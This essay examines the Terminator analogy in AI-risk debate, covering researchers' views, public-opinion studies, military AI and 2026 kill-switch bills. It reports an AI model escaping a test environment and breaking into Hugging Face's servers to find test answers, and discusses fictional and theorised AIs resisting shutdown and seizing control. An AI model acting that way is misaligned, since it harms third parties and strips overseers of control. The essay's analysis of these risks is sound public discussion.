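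In Seoul that October, LeCun said that AI taking over the world was only science fiction. He argued that today's systems aren't clever enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually in many fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear. He added that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. The remarks are in 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* ("Yann LeCun: 'AI rule over humanity is science fiction'"). His appeal to gradual progress is weak for the same reason as Shermer's, because gradual progress can still be fast.

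Russell had used the same comparison in January to make the opposite point. He said in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) ("It's time to get rid of the CEO") that companies should have to prove their AI is safe, but that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an airplane and hard to define for AI. The analogy with jets is weak here because engineers can test a wing against a known load, but nobody has a full list of what a general-purpose AI must never do.

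In 2019 Bengio thought it reasonable to expect a solution, but he has since moved toward Russell's view. In the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, he warns of machines with their own "preservation goals".

### Is Skynet malicious?

Piper's "deep loathing" doesn't appear in either film's account of the war. Reese describes camps where the machines methodically kill and dispose of the survivors, but he mentions no cruelty for its own sake.

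Yglesias notes that the two films give Skynet different reasons to attack. In the first, as Reese tells it, Skynet decides that people are a threat before they have done anything to it. In the sequel, Skynet is a little more sympathetic because people are trying to destroy it. In both films, it attacks to remove a threat.

Skluug goes further and calls the plot a case of instrumental convergence, but the dialogue doesn't quite establish that. Instrumental convergence requires a goal that a shutdown would frustrate, and no character says that Skynet fought back so that it could keep defending the country. Yglesias supplies such a goal himself when he writes that Skynet had some kind of instruction to eliminate threats. The dialogue fits just as well with a plain will to live that came with self-awareness, which Zador and LeCun find implausible. Their article describes the usual science-fiction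 computer as one that will do whatever it must to survive, and this fits Skynet better than Piper's description does.

The idea of a hateful Skynet may come from other stories. Skluug suggests *The Matrix*, in which a machine agent calls humanity a plague. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, by contrast, the computer HAL turns on the crew after they discuss disconnecting it, and skluug thinks it does so to protect the mission. HAL is a clearer case of instrumental convergence than Skynet because the audience knows its mission.

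Even without malice, Skynet differs from the AI Russell describes because it targets people. Russell told reporters in 2026 that AI might take control with human civilization as "collateral damage", The Jakarta Post reports, and in his cancer example the machine isn't hostile to its victims. Someone who took the film literally would watch for hostility and could miss a machine that was indifferent.

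### An uneven fight

In the films, Skynet loses its war to soldiers living in tunnels. Skluug observes that the machines never do anything especially clever, and says the contest is even because otherwise there would be no film. If a real AI were far more capable than people, the danger would be "worse than Terminator".

Yudkowsky (2007) made the point earlier in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that films about robot armies lead people to imagine a long struggle and ask who will win. He thought a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might win before any struggle began.

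The film may also exaggerate the danger by having Skynet attack so early. LeCun's remark about physical limits applies well to Skynet, which starts a nuclear war while it still depends on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. A cleverer machine would presumably wait until it could do without them. An early attack like the one in August 1997 would then be less likely, but a long period without an attack would be only weak evidence of safety.

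Other researchers expect no single decisive attack. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described two ways people might lose control of AI, and journalists have used his work to argue that an AI disaster wouldn't resemble the film. In a comment that skluug quotes, Christiano objected that his second scenario, in which AI systems seek influence, "really is more like Terminator", because by influence he also meant control of the military.

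### Films and analogies as evidence

A film is evidence of a danger only if people are more likely to make it in a world where the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, the film changes the odds that the danger is real by the factor P(film | real danger) / P(film | no danger). Cameron needed a frightening enemy in either case, so this factor is close to 1 and the odds barely change. For the same reason, a scenario's resemblance to a film is not a good reason to dismiss it, and LeCun's description of AI takeover as science fiction added nothing to his other reasons for rejecting it.

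Skluug replies, in effect, that writers imagine AI turning on humanity because this could really happen. That may be true, but if so, the writers had an argument for the danger, and anyone can examine it without the film.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom describes a "good-story bias". If films shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the probability of whatever makes a good story. He writes that a sudden extinction with no survivors may be much more probable than heroes beating back robot warriors, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". Correcting for the bias means giving less weight to dramatic scenarios and more to dull ones. Bostrom adds that this could raise our estimate of the total risk, so discounting Skynet is not by itself a reason to feel safer.

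Yudkowsky writes that people who had seen the Terminator films "didn't hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997", yet when someone proposes building a very smart AI, they ask, didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*? He thinks they treat the story as something that happened on another planet. He once caught himself doing the same with a Vernor Vinge novel, when he indignantly defended a character as "crippled" before remembering that the man didn't exist.

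He also objects to the detail in stories, because an author has to settle everything and can't write "I don't know". Yudkowsky measures this detail in bits, each of which halves the odds. A scenario specific enough to need 100 bits starts at odds of 1 to 2^100, and it takes 98 bits of evidence just to raise them to 1 to 4. Asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" skips the work of finding that evidence. This objection largely doesn't apply to Skluug's two claims, because they leave out nearly every detail of the plot, but that also means they draw little from the film.

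Some critics would give up all analogies for AI, including those drawn from real life. One objects to comparing AI training to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming until it grows up and attacks its owner. The critic argues that a golden retriever would fit just as well, and that speakers pick the animal that suits their conclusion. Such a comparison can show that an outcome is possible, but it leaves listeners feeling that they have learned how AI works and how likely the outcome is. The critic wants detailed arguments about the systems themselves, and expects future AI to be trained on human data, sold to people who want to trust it, and inspected along the way.

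Another writer answered that this expectation is also an informal guess about systems that don't exist yet, and no more rigorous than an analogy. That is partly true, but people can at least check whether a guess about training and inspection turns out wrong. Russell's coffee robot has a similar advantage over Skynet because, although it is a toy example, anyone who rejects its conclusion can say which number they would change.

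## What the comparison does to public opinion and policy

Researchers who dislike the Terminator comparison often say that the films frighten people out of proportion to any real danger. Several made this complaint to the BBC in 2019, when *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened. Yoshua Bengio said the films' picture of AI was "really not coherent" with how AI systems are built. Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, said an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". The BBC's article, *Why Terminator*, compares the films with *Jaws*, which gave many people a false idea of sharks.

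Part of the complaint is out of date. Grefenstette argued that AI was still progressing in very specific skills, which stopped being true once companies released general-purpose language models. Bengio has since begun giving warnings himself. But the claim that films distort public opinion doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

Two of the researchers saw some good in the films. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought *Dark Fate* might make people consider future wars, and Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, was glad of anything that drew attention to autonomous weapons. News outlets annoyed her more, because they put stills from the films on stories about small technical advances. She wanted them to show instead the cubicles of the people who develop AI.

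### Surveys of the public

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether killer-robot images change opinion. They published the experiment in 2018 and summarized it for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about lethal autonomous weapons, and varied whether the questions called them "killer robots", as campaigners for a ban do. They also asked which hit films and series people had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film question before the weapons questions, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it after.

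Neither the label nor the order of the questions changed how many people opposed the weapons. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and more so if they had just been asked about films, but this was true only of the most devoted fans. When people explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and few mentioned science fiction.

This is good evidence that mentioning killer robots doesn't greatly change public opinion by itself, but it can't rule out a small effect. With 500 people in each half and opinion split about evenly, chance can produce a gap of about 6 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.062), so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect of 3 points.

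A larger problem is that nearly everyone in both halves already knew about the Terminator, so the experiment measures the effect of one more reminder rather than thirty years of the films. The result for fans is also hard to interpret, because people choose how much science fiction to watch, and heavy viewers may differ from others in many ways. They didn't choose the order of the questions, so that part of the finding is stronger, but chance results are more common in small subgroups.

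Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 500 people in each of four countries. They asked directly whether portrayals of weaponized AI in popular culture had influenced people's thinking on regulation, and then asked respondents to explain how.

| Country | Said popular culture had influenced them | Answered "I don't know" when asked to explain |
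|---|---|---|
| India | 57% | 50% |
| United States | 51% | 42% |
| France | 39% | 58% |
| Japan | Most (51%) were unsure | 76% |

Half of Americans reported an influence, but many people couldn't say what it was. Most of those who gave a substantive answer favored regulation without mentioning popular culture. When people described their worries in their own words, they often mentioned someone using AI for bad purposes or weapons malfunctioning, neither of which is the plot of a Terminator film. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator image "might be less influential than widely assumed". They don't claim to have measured cause and effect, and answering their question requires people to know where their opinions came from, which is difficult.

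### What students picture and what they expect

The Terminator may be the first thing people picture even if it doesn't change what they believe. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them in science or engineering programs. They interviewed 30 in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and another 30 in 2024–25. The students described the worst and best futures with AI and robots they could imagine, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they said what they expected to happen.

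For many of the 60 interviewees, the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." About a third used a famous film as shorthand, assuming the interviewer knew the plot, and one student answered only "Like the Matrix!" Fifty interviewees brought up science fiction unprompted, though 45 of the 60 said they didn't like the genre.

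Few of the students treated the films as forecasts. Two thought science fiction was highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and nearly everyone else thought it exaggerated a real problem. They tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. They found good futures harder to describe. They hoped for better medicine and schools, but when they went into detail they mostly talked about smart homes and robots that do the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and think it exists because so few well-known stories have AI turning out well.

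Interviews like these show how people use a film when they think aloud, which a survey with fixed answers can't do, but interviews with sixty students in one city can't show how common the habit is. Asking for a very negative future invites a film plot, so the students may think about the Terminator much less on an ordinary day. The second group relied less on films and more on their own experience with programs such as ChatGPT. This change is plausible, but the two groups were made up of different students, so some of it may be due to who took part.

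Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had referred to it. This is a reason to distrust self-reports, including those in the four-country survey. However, people can mention a film without getting any of their beliefs from it.

The three studies give little support to the idea that the films have frightened the general public into opposing AI. They fit somewhat better with Kelsey Piper's complaint that killer robots make the subject look ridiculous. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film, and putting the danger two centuries away has a similar effect. That is their interpretation of the interviews, though, and it would take an experiment to show whether the resemblance makes people less concerned.

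### The Terminator conundrum

Officials also refer to the films. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". Kellman and Bahr explain that he meant the problem of machines that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the law or the rules. He imagined a weapon like a Terminator, with "no conscience" about what happens on the battlefield. A country that waits for rules may fall behind a less careful rival, but if it goes ahead without them, it may field a weapon for which nobody is clearly responsible.

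Selva's example is the robot, not Skynet. A weapon that picks its own targets could kill the wrong people without deciding to start a war, so rules for such weapons address different dangers from rules for nuclear command.

CISAC's *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, a summary from a Stanford security center, describes references like Selva's as "rhetorical repertoires" that defense officials use to explain what is at stake. But talk of Terminators may draw attention away from more mundane uses of AI, such as sorting data and advising commanders. One example is Israel's Lavender system. Kellman and Bahr report that it rates people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. A Reddit user joked that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. The Israeli military says that its analysts examine the targets independently. If they do, a ban on weapons that act without people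 would not apply to Lavender, even if its scores strongly influence who is killed.

Diplomats have debated such a ban at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Two of the researchers behind the four-country survey also compared the United States' written submissions from 2014 to 2022 with the stories in the first two films. They found that the US credited autonomous weapons with the same three virtues as the second film's hero, the reprogrammed Terminator who guards John Connor: he protects people, obeys a human's orders and shoots with superhuman accuracy.

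Campaigners for a ban can therefore cite the assassin in the 1984 film, and governments that don't want to rule such weapons out can cite the bodyguard in the 1991 sequel. It is less clear that the films influenced the American position at all. Armies made similar claims for guided bombs, and a lawyer who had never seen *Terminator 2* could have written that accurate weapons spare civilians. The resemblance found between the two sets of stories doesn't show where the diplomats got theirs.

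### Cameron's warnings and the case against using films

Cameron has publicly warned about AI for several years. In a 2023 interview with the Canadian network CTV, he called the weaponization of AI "the biggest danger" and said it leaves "no ability to de-escalate". In a 2024 video he said the Skynet problem "is an actual thing". His more recent remark about a "Terminator-style apocalypse" was also about weapons. He doesn't oppose AI in general, and in September 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, a company that makes image generators.

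Kellman and Bahr doubt that James Cameron meant *The Terminator* as a warning when he made it, and their doubt fits what is known about how he wrote it. His present warnings have to be judged on the reasons he gives, because inventing Skynet doesn't make him an authority on how real systems behave. His worry about de-escalation is reasonable. In Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises, no language model chose a concession.

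Some people want fiction kept out of the discussion altogether. A Fox News opinion piece says that fictional AIs should stay in the molten steel into which the Terminator sinks at the end of *Terminator 2*. It argues that lawmakers who have film villains in mind will write rules that don't fit real systems, and so will lose benefits that the consulting firm PwC put at $15.7 trillion by 2030. Films also leave out practical limits, since almost every fictional AI runs on energy and materials that nobody has.

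The piece's main example involves a film outside the *Terminator* series. In 2023 Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that October he signed a long executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. By that account, Biden may well have been worried before he saw it, and the order, which had been in preparation for months, would probably have been much the same without the film. The second example is weaker. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy". He is criticized in the piece for equating fiction with fact, but he was saying that the danger was real.

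A better version of the argument is that scary stories may lead people to support drastic measures, such as a moratorium on advanced AI, which can be hard to undo because people tend to stick with existing rules. But the same reasoning applies to doing nothing, which is also a policy that people get used to. A rule inspired by a film may be good or bad, and the way to find out is to look at what it requires and what its drawbacks would be.

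### "Skynet Day" and the kill-switch bills

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kellman and Bahr write that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for July 22, when the news alarmed people around the world, but that the Skynet of the films is "not at hand". The nickname comes from the films' day when a machine turns on people, but nobody died in the July incident and the model wasn't attacking humanity.

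Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science, described the model more usefully in *AI is already too powerful* (2026). He wrote that it was "just trying to finish its homework", because it had gone looking for the answers to a test. He thought this should scare people "more, not less". If he sends his son to buy milk with $4 and it now costs $5, the boy comes home without milk rather than robbing a bank. Lieu argued that an AI agent fixed on its goal has no such common sense, and that someone could also give it a bad goal on purpose.

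Rep. Ted Lieu's example resembles Stuart Russell's coffee robot, and he used it to argue for the AI Kill Switch Act without mentioning Skynet. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. It would require the largest AI developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown if a model posed a catastrophic risk, or a shutdown as a last resort. Supporters quoted by Lieu's office said that no law now guarantees that companies can do this. Lieu cited polling in which 86 percent of voters wanted companies to have this ability.

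News coverage of the bill introduced the Terminator comparison. Yona opens *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* with the films and jokes that the bill is meant to stop advanced models from treating them as a future to work toward.

The same thing happened in the Senate. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had written an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Unlike in Lieu's bill, the company would decide when to use it. On September 16 Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip its usual steps if no member objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, as Touchberry reported in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026). Despite that headline, the objection left the bill alive, but Kennedy had little hope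 of passing it any other way. He said that there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The day before Kennedy's request, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no movement on his bill or on rival ones from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley.

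Fox News put "'Terminator' fears" in its headline, and Lower (2026) titled an article *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*. But The Express Tribune (2026), in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, quotes both senators, and neither mentions the film. Kennedy was worried about AI that improves itself until people can't control it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay.

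Paul's question about the bill's breadth is fair, and a lawmaker could answer it by defining "advanced" more narrowly. The film raises the harder question of whether a shutdown switch would work. Skynet's operators try to shut it down, and their attempt starts the war because Skynet already controls the missiles. A legally required switch protects people only if they use it in time and the system can't get around it. Anyone who took *Terminator 2* as a guide to policy would care at least as much about what the machine is connected to.

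### Trump's "hoax"

Two days before Kennedy's attempt, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was a sufficient guardrail himself, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In another post he mocked the fear that "Robots will be marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all!" RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) quotes this line and his comparison to warnings about climate change.

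He didn't name the Terminator, but the films depict the danger as marching robots. Such robots are easier to laugh at than a model that breaks into another company to find the answers to a test. Piper was worried about the image being used this way, and a president did so less than two months after the Hugging Face incident.

In late July, when a reporter asked about the same incident, Trump said "We're looking at controls" and that he didn't want restrictions to leave the country second to China, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*. The incident explains his interest in controls, and competition with China explains his reluctance to impose them, better than the films do.
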